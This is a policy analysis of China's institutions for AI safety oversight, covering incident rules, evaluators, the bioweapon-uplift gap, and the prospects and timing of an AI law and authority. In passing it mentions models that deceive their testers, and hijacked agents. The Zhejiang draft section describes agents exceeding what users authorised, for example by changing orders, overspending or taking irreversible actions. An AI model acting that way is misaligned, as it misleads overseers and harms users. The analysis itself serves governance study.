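Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, most companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure must report them to their industry regulator and the police within one hour. Officials grade an incident by its effects, such as how long a system failed or how many people's data leaked.

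These rules would cover an AI agent that broke into a hospital's network. They fit less well when a model deceives the people testing it or turns out to be good at designing toxins, because no network has failed and nobody has lost any data. Developers can learn the most about a model's dangers from test results like these, but no public body has a clear right to receive them.

Emergency response also grew out of cybersecurity. The CAC works with CNCERT and with emergency teams linked to the industry and public security ministries. These teams know how to contain an attack and restore a network, skills they would need if someone used AI to attack a power grid. It is less clear who would decide to switch off a general-purpose model on which thousands of hospitals, banks and factories depended. The NDRC's plan for an AI emergency system implies that the existing arrangements are not enough.

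The ethics measures include an "emergency procedure" for approving urgent AI projects faster, for example during an epidemic. It lets a committee review a project within 72 hours. If the project also needs outside experts, the committee should finish its own part within 36 hours. The procedure does not help officials deal with a model that has gone wrong.

Officials have fairly strong powers over a product that is already on the market. They can suspend a public generative AI service and, as the DiDi case showed, get Chinese app stores to remove a product within days. A company that refused to comply would risk the rest of its business.

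Withdrawal works much less well for open models. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 notes that users may remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot update every copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the model, an order to the developer achieves little. Because leading Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, China has more reason than most countries to test before release.

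### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The association began in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. In Chinese it is called a "network", which is more accurate. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council.

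Unlike the other members of the group, CCID has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for several industry associations, or represent development interests among people more concerned with safety. They also think a network suited the government because the government did not have to choose one of several institutions with similar claims.

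An NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports the association, but the terms of that support are unclear. In its founding document, the association called for early-warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic risks. When Elmgren and colleagues studied the association in 2025, it had no dedicated staff to set those thresholds, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Its address and telephone number belonged to Tsinghua.

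The association is not a regulator, because no law or State Council decision lets it demand a model from a company, inspect a developer or impose a fine. Its members remain separate institutions, and some build advanced AI themselves. If the association gained regulatory powers in its present form, the Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory would help judge models that compete with their own.

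The association has become somewhat more active since its launch. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it held panels with foreign experts and took up the safety commitments that companies had made through CAICT's alliance. But the Asia Society found in 2026 that the association still did not test models itself, although some of its members did. The Asia Society also suggested that talks with the United States could push China to concentrate testing in a smaller group of members with more authority. That would be a much larger change than any the association has made so far.

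The association may also lose part of its diplomatic role. In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a planned international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety diplomacy. The latest framework is consistent with this prediction, since its principle on international cooperation mentions the new organisation but not the association. However, the two could do different jobs, with one negotiating between governments and the other bringing scientists together.

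Ministries handle formal diplomacy on AI. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side in the first government talks with the United States on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and a vice science minister represented China at the Paris summit. After the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Donald Trump, Beijing announced a new dialogue on AI. The foreign ministry can present China's position there, but the Asia Society notes that the ministry lacks the technical staff to assess a model and the rank to direct the CAC or the industry ministry. If the two countries agreed to test whether models help with biological weapons, another Chinese body would have to make developers comply.

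### The state security minister's call

In September 2026, state security minister Chen Yixin called for an AI risk control system but did not specify who would run it, at least in China Daily's summary. He wanted a supervision platform and cooperation between departments, both of which could exist without a new authority.

Most of the dangers in Chen's article are threats to the state, including espionage, political rumours and AI-assisted attacks on computer systems. Chen wrote that hostile forces could use generative AI to spread harmful information cheaply and on a large scale, and called this a direct threat to China's political security. A system built around these concerns would give the security services more work, but it might not include scientists to check whether a model could help someone develop a dangerous pathogen.

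The article appeared in a magazine that the CAC publishes, which may mean that the ministry and the CAC agree on the subject. It also makes the ministry seem less likely to be trying to take over the CAC's work. But officials often write for each other's publications, so this is weak evidence about who would lead.

### Whether China has an empowered evaluator

The Asia Society concludes that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It argues that the people with the specialised skill to test these models work outside the agencies that have authority.

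The filing system is the main evidence that China already has an empowered evaluator in the ordinary sense, because the CAC can examine an AI service offered to the public and delay its launch. Military or intelligence institutes may also test models for weapons-related abilities in secret, without foreign researchers knowing.

The judgement still holds for the most serious dangers. The CAC has power over services offered to the public, but not over every advanced model, and Wang's remarks suggest that testing lags behind the technology. The CAC has another reason to concentrate on content because its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. The institutes that do test models for weapons risks and deception depend on developers' cooperation. According to the Asia Society, they also seem to lack the close links with biosecurity and security agencies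 needed for classified tests.

The United States has a similar problem. Its main testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with companies and cannot block a release. But the US energy department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in classified conditions since 2024, so weapons experts and AI developers work together in at least one part of the government. This did not require a national AI authority. China could copy the arrangement by connecting the Shanghai AI Laboratory to biosecurity experts and giving the CAC the power to act on their findings.

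The Asia Society's judgement supports bringing skill and power together. A new authority would be another way to do that, but one staffed mostly by lawyers and inspectors would not meet the need any better than the CAC does.

### A model that can help make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou is testing a large model a month before launch. A tester pretends to be someone with little training who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen. The model corrects the mistakes in the tester's plan, and nobody outside the company knows about it.

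The company's clearest duty is to report a change in risk to its own ethics committee. If the ethics measures cover the project, its leader must do this promptly, and the committee can suspend the work. This is a real safeguard, but the company chose the committee and may have spent heavily on the model.

The company's duty to tell the government is much less certain. The incident rules probably do not apply, because no system has failed. Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing it, retrain the model and report to "the relevant competent department". But those measures do not apply until the company offers its service to the public. If the tester had made the same discovery after launch, the company would probably have had to report it.

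Officials might learn of the result through the second ethics review. If the company's model can influence public opinion, the company must undergo a new review and apply to the experts again after a significant change in risk. It could avoid this if its CAC filing already covered ethics. The filing would then reveal the danger only if the CAC asked about it or the company volunteered the information.

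A responsible company that found its model to be dangerous would probably call its local cyberspace office, which it already deals with, but few people there could judge the finding. Under the Biosecurity Law, China also has a national coordination mechanism for biosecurity that includes the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs authorities and the military. Its members know about pathogens, but legislators designed the law mainly for diseases, laboratories and biological materials, and it does not require AI developers to report dangerous models.

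Who can stop the release depends on what the company plans to do with the model.

| Plan | Who can stop it beforehand | What officials can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a public chatbot in China | The ethics committee; the CAC, by not accepting the filing | Suspend the service |
| Let anyone download the model | The ethics committee; the CAC if it treats the release as a public service | Remove it from Chinese sites, but not from users' computers |
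| Use the model only inside the company | The ethics committee | Order a correction if the research endangers national security or public health |

The last power comes from the law on scientific progress, which lets the responsible department order a correction when research is dangerous or unethical. Officials could also try to use this power before a public release. It is broad enough to cover the Hangzhou model, but the law does not specify which department is responsible for a chatbot that can provide dangerous biological information.

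In practice, China's leaders could stop any of these plans within hours, whatever the statutes say. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to ignore a direct order from the CAC or the state security ministry. The greater concern is that nobody with that power might hear about the test in time, particularly if the company planned an open release that nobody could undo.

The permit procedure in version 1.0 of the Model AI Law could reveal the danger before release if the model were on the Negative List. Under the Scholars' Draft, the danger could remain unknown outside the company until after release. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to report results that show such a danger to a named department, possibly the CAC, before release. That department would need biologists it could consult the same day.

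## How a new authority could be created, and where the AI law stands

China could pass an AI law without creating an AI authority, or the reverse. The legislature passes laws, while the party leadership decides on major new organisations, and the two decisions can come years apart.

The Personal Information Protection Law gave new powers to existing regulators without creating a new one. The National Data Administration opened in 2023 with no new statute to enforce. An AI authority created the same way could take over the CAC's filing work, because the rules for that work already exist, but it would need new legislation before it could issue permits for models.

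Chinese regulators already enforce rules on AI companies without an AI law. In June 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office opened investigations into three companies that had brought back generative AI services the office had ordered offline. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* describes this as the first public case of a Chinese regulator formally penalising AI companies under rules such as the generative AI measures.

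### Who can create which kind of body

The approval an AI authority needs depends on its rank. Under the State Council Organic Law, the premier proposes a new ministry, and the NPC or, between annual sessions, its Standing Committee approves it. The State Council can create lower-ranking bodies itself. A 1997 State Council regulation describes what each kind of body does, and the Legislation Law determines which can issue departmental rules.

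| Kind of body | Who creates it | Can it issue departmental rules? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or commission | The NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Industry ministry |
| Body directly under the State Council | The State Council | Yes, if it has administrative powers | Market regulator |
| National bureau under a ministry | The State Council | Normally not; the parent ministry issues them | National Data Administration |
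| Working office of the State Council | The State Council | No | State Council Research Office |
| Party commission and its office | The party's Central Committee | No, only party documents | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |

The name "National AI Office" in Zhou Hui's draft could be confusing. Under the 1997 regulation, a working office helps the premier with a particular subject and has no independent administrative powers. An AI office of that type could not grant permits unless the law expressly gave it that power. The CAC's Chinese name also ends in "office", but the State Council separately gave it regulatory powers in 2014.

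A bureau under the NDRC, like the data administration, would be easier to set up than a ministry. But it would normally need the NDRC to issue its rules.

The 1997 regulation discourages new coordination bodies where an existing one can do the work, so the mechanism in the Scholars' Draft might have to operate inside the NDRC or the CAC. The regulation also lets coordination bodies impose temporary administrative measures in special or urgent circumstances, with the State Council's consent. A coordination body could perhaps use this power to restrict a faulty model that hospitals, banks and factories all relied on.

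### How a new body gets its duties and staff

Large reorganisations begin in the party. In both 2018 and 2023, the Central Committee approved a plan at the end of February and the NPC approved the State Council's part of it in March. For each new body, these plans set out little beyond its general purpose, where it belongs and which functions it takes from other departments.

A document that officials call the "three fixes" (三定) later fixes the new body's duties, internal departments and number of staff. The party's Central Institutional Organisation Commission, which controls posts across the party and government, oversees this work. The State Administration for Market Regulation opened in April 2018, but its document took effect only on 30 July. Until then, its staff had to rely largely on the plan and on the duties they had brought with them.

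The market regulator's document also divides work between it and other bodies, including the police, the agriculture ministry and the health commission. A similar passage for an AI authority could settle whether the authority or the drug regulator handled diagnostic software, and whether the CAC kept responsibility for its filings. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law leaves both questions open, and the leadership could answer them without changing the law's text.

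Staff would be harder to find. In 2023 the government cut posts in central departments by 5 per cent and planned to reassign most of them to priority fields. An AI authority might receive some posts from a similar cut, but it would probably take most of its first employees from the CAC and the industry ministry. Both have few people who can test advanced models. Chinese agencies often give technical work to affiliated institutes that have more freedom over hiring, so the testers might work in one of those.

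### Statutes that name a regulator by its function

Chinese laws often identify a regulator by what it does. The Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law refer to "the state cyberspace department" (国家网信部门) and never use the CAC's formal name. The term is understood to mean the CAC, but the leadership could rename the agency or give its work to a successor without amending either law.

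Letting the State Council choose who enforces a law can be useful, as competition law shows. In the 2007 Anti-Monopoly Law, legislators gave enforcement to whichever bodies the State Council designated. The leadership could therefore move the work to the market regulator in 2018 without waiting for the legislature, which did not amend the law until 2022.

In April 2018 the NPC's Standing Committee decided that the bodies taking over duties in that year's reorganisation would perform them before it amended the laws that named the previous bodies. Even a law that named the CAC would therefore not prevent a later transfer of its duties to an AI authority.

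An AI law could refer only to "the State Council department responsible for AI". Legislators could then pass it without deciding whether that department should be the CAC, the NDRC or a new authority. But a developer with an alarming test result would not know from the law whom to call, so the State Council would have to designate a department before the law took effect.

Legislators can also require the government to set up a body. They did this for competition policy in the Anti-Monopoly Law and for food safety in a 2009 law, and both times the State Council set up a commission of senior officials to coordinate departments. These precedents suggest that a body created directly by an AI law would more likely be a commission of that kind than a regulator with its own inspectors.

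### The reorganisation calendar

Since 1988, the government has reorganised the State Council every five years, in the March when a newly elected NPC first meets. The present NPC's term ends in March 2028, so the next regular opportunity to create an AI authority is the new NPC's first session that month. A party congress due in autumn 2027 will choose a new Central Committee, which would probably approve any reorganisation plan in February 2028.

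In the last two reorganisations, the market regulator opened within a month of the NPC's approval, and the data administration took more than seven months. An AI authority approved in March 2028 might therefore open between April and late October. That would meet the Third Plenum's 2029 deadline but leave little time to build the oversight system if the authority had to start from nothing.

The leadership does not always wait for a regular reorganisation to create or strengthen an agency. It strengthened the CAC in 2014, a year after one reorganisation and four years before the next. In May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government opened the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration under the health commission. A serious AI accident might also prompt the leadership to create an AI authority between reorganisations.

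The premier could also propose a new ministry at the NPC's annual session in March 2027, or the State Council could create a smaller body at any time. But a large change in 2027 would come months before a party congress that is likely to replace many senior officials, and only a year before the regular reorganisation. Unless something urgent happens, a large change seems more likely in 2028.

### How the official plans for a law changed

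The State Council and the NPC's Standing Committee each publish a yearly legislative plan. The table shows how they have treated AI. DigiChina reported the 2023 announcement, Geopolitechs described the next two years, and Legal Daily quoted the plans published on 11 May 2026.

| Year | State Council's plan | Standing Committee's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Prepare a draft AI law for the legislature | – |
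| 2024 | Prepare a draft AI law for the legislature | – |
| 2025 | "Advance legislation for the sound development of AI" | Relevant departments to research and draft promptly; deliberation "as appropriate" |
| 2026 | Speed up comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI | Nearly the same as in 2025 |

The main change came in 2025, when the State Council stopped listing a draft AI law in its yearly plan. Zhang Linghan, a drafter of the Scholars' Draft, argued in Legal Daily that this did not make the law less important or urgent. In her view, the government wanted to coordinate a main AI law with separate laws on data, algorithms and particular industries. She pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law had also disappeared from some yearly plans before it passed, and the Noise Pollution Law had passed under a different title from the one first planned.

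Zhang's examples show that a missing bill can return, but all of them eventually became law. A fair test would also include the bills that disappeared and never came back. She had also spent years arguing for an AI law, so she had reason to interpret the change optimistically. The simplest explanation is that in 2025 the government still wanted legislation but was less committed to passing a single law soon.

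The 2026 plan supports part of her interpretation. "Comprehensive" legislation is closer to one national law, but the State Council also wanted faster work on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee's wording hardly changed. Zhi Zhenfeng described its AI legislation as a preparatory item, which means the committee has not committed to considering a bill by a particular date. The government, which would probably have to produce the bill, has therefore shown more urgency than the legislature.

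Quan Heng, the party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, and several other members of the legislature also proposed an AI law in 2025. According to Geopolitechs, they wanted four classes of AI: prohibited practices, high-risk systems under strict regulation, systems with transparency risks, and low-risk systems. This closely resembles the EU's AI Act. Geopolitechs thought the legislature was unlikely to adopt such a law, and expected something between a full AI law and the present collection of rules. The published summary of the proposal calls for regulatory mechanisms but does not specify which body would run them.

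In December 2025, Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and a vice president of Zhang's university, urged progress on AI legislation in Legal Daily, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). At the March 2026 session, Li Shiliang, a deputy who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, recommended steady progress, as Zhong reported for the prosecutors' newspaper.

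The courts provide another reason to legislate. Phoebe Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (2026) links the growing number of cases to demands for a comprehensive legal framework. Judges mostly need clear rules on issues such as copyright, privacy and liability. They could apply these rules whether China had one AI regulator or several, so pressure from the courts makes a law more likely but not a new authority.

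### What the NDRC's statements show

NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said on 31 July 2026 that the commission would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Most of his remarks concerned growth, including research on large models, sites for trying out AI applications and support for new companies. He also wanted systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, according to Sina's report of the briefing.

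Jiang's list is weak evidence that Xi Jinping had given this work to the NDRC, because any department might repeat the leader's words. Xi had used nearly the same words two weeks earlier, at the World AI Conference on 17 July. Xinhua quotes him calling for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Jiang repeated both the list and the comparison.

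On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, was more specific about the law. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), Wang promised a systematic review of China's experience in governing AI and faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, which would provide the main structure for other AI rules. Wang also mentioned separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, much as the State Council had in May. The word "basic", which was not in the State Council's sentence on comprehensive legislation, suggests one central law on which the others would build, roughly as Zhang Linghan had predicted.

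The NDRC is probably helping to draft the AI law, since it has promised to review past experience and speed up the legislation. This would also fit Sheehan's account of the NDRC as the coordinator of AI policy. However, the justice minister made a similar promise in March, and the justice ministry normally reviews government bills before they reach the legislature. The Standing Committee's plan leaves the drafting to "relevant parties". The NDRC may be leading the work, sharing it or speaking for a group of departments.

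The statements are even weaker evidence about who would enforce the law. The Legislative Affairs Commission, which serves the NPC's Standing Committee, led the drafting of the Personal Information Protection Law but does not regulate companies. A closer precedent is the Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025, which the NDRC and the justice ministry led in drafting. Under that law, the NDRC coordinates policy for private businesses while other departments keep their own duties. A similar AI law would make the NDRC's coordinating role official and could leave filings and penalties with the CAC.

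Neither official announced a new authority or an official draft of the law, according to these reports.

### The Zhejiang University draft

Scholars have continued to write their own drafts. Zhejiang University's law school and three legal research institutes published version 1.0 of theirs in October 2026, as Caixin reported. They released version 2.0, which adds rules for AI agents, at a forum in Hangzhou on 7 November. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (Yang Feng, 2026) explains these rules in detail but does not mention a regulator to enforce them.

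Many of the rules concern what an agent may do for its user. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gave the example of ordering a meal. If the user only asks an agent to compare prices at two restaurants, it may not place an order. If the user chooses a dish and sets a budget, it may not change the dish or spend more. Before an agent takes an action that could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as transferring money or deleting important data, a person must confirm the action or set limits on it.

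Suppose an AI agent pays a bill twice. The user can complain to the company that provides the agent, and that company must handle the complaint even if the fault lies in another company's model or payment tool. If the user asks for relevant records, whoever holds them should normally answer within 15 working days. Each company pays compensation according to its fault, its control over the process and its part in causing the loss. Courts could apply most of these rules without an AI regulator.

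Under the draft, a food-ordering platform that lets some agents order through its software interface must publish its conditions for access, and it may not reject an agent merely because it belongs to a rival. A small company shut out by a large platform could go bankrupt while waiting for a court, so it would want a regulator that could act quickly. The market regulator is the obvious choice because it already enforces competition law. The CAC would have a better claim to enforce the draft's safeguards against hijacked agents. A single AI authority would have to take over parts of both jobs or work closely with both bodies.

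Li, together with scholars and lawyers from other institutions, also published ten voluntary rules on agents' access to platforms. They made the rules voluntary because no law yet covered the subject, according to Hangzhou Net's *打破AI“围墙花园” 智能体跨生态基础规则倡议在杭发布* (2026). Voluntary rules need no regulator, but the platforms that gain most from excluding competitors have the least reason to adopt them.

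### Local AI laws

Provinces and cities have moved faster than the national legislature. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022 and put their departments for industry and information technology in charge of developing the AI industry. By mid-October 2026, according to 瞭望 (Outlook), local legislators had begun to review drafts in Jiangsu province and in Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen. Guangzhou's draft was close to its third reading, and Guangdong province and Hangzhou had consulted the public on theirs.

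All of these are laws to promote the industry, but the new drafts contain more on safety than the 2022 laws. They bring together requirements for safety assessments, ethics reviews, algorithm filing and content labels, which existing departments already supervise. Outlook's survey does not mention a new AI regulator in any of them.

Hangzhou's development and reform commission, the local counterpart of the NDRC, wrote the city's draft AI law. The public sent comments to the city's justice bureau, according to Hangzhou Net's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026). The draft makes the human resources department responsible for monitoring AI's effects on jobs. The NDRC could likewise write a national law that gives some of the work to other departments.

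Some local drafts go further than national rules. Jiangsu's draft would require providers of AI for health care, finance, courts and public administration to explain an algorithm's decision to a person whose rights it affected. A patient in Nanjing could then demand an explanation of a diagnostic model's result, but a patient in a neighboring province might not be able to. Quan Heng and the other deputies similarly argued in 2025 that local rules rank too low to deal with AI that people use across regions.

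Local laws are weak evidence of what the national government will choose. A city can divide work among its own departments, but it cannot take powers from the CAC or create a regulator for models used throughout China. The people Outlook interviewed also wanted national legislators to deal with liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions.

### The steps from a draft to a working law

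After officials draft an AI law, the justice ministry would normally review it and the State Council would approve it before sending it to the NPC's Standing Committee. The committee usually considers a bill three times and publishes it for comment. The Private Economy Promotion Law took about four months from first reading to adoption, the Personal Information Protection Law ten months and the Cybersecurity Law seventeen.

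If an AI bill reached the committee in March 2027, it could pass between summer 2027 and August 2028. Legislators might be finishing the law just as the leadership decided whether to include an AI authority in the 2028 reorganisation. If the law referred to "the department responsible for AI", they could finish it without waiting for that decision.

Version 1.0 of Zhou Hui's draft requires the National AI Office to publish the Negative List at least six months before the law takes effect, so waiting for the office to open would delay the law further. If the office opened in October 2028, the law could not take effect before April 2029, even if the list were ready on the office's first day. Existing departments could start writing such a list as soon as the law passed.
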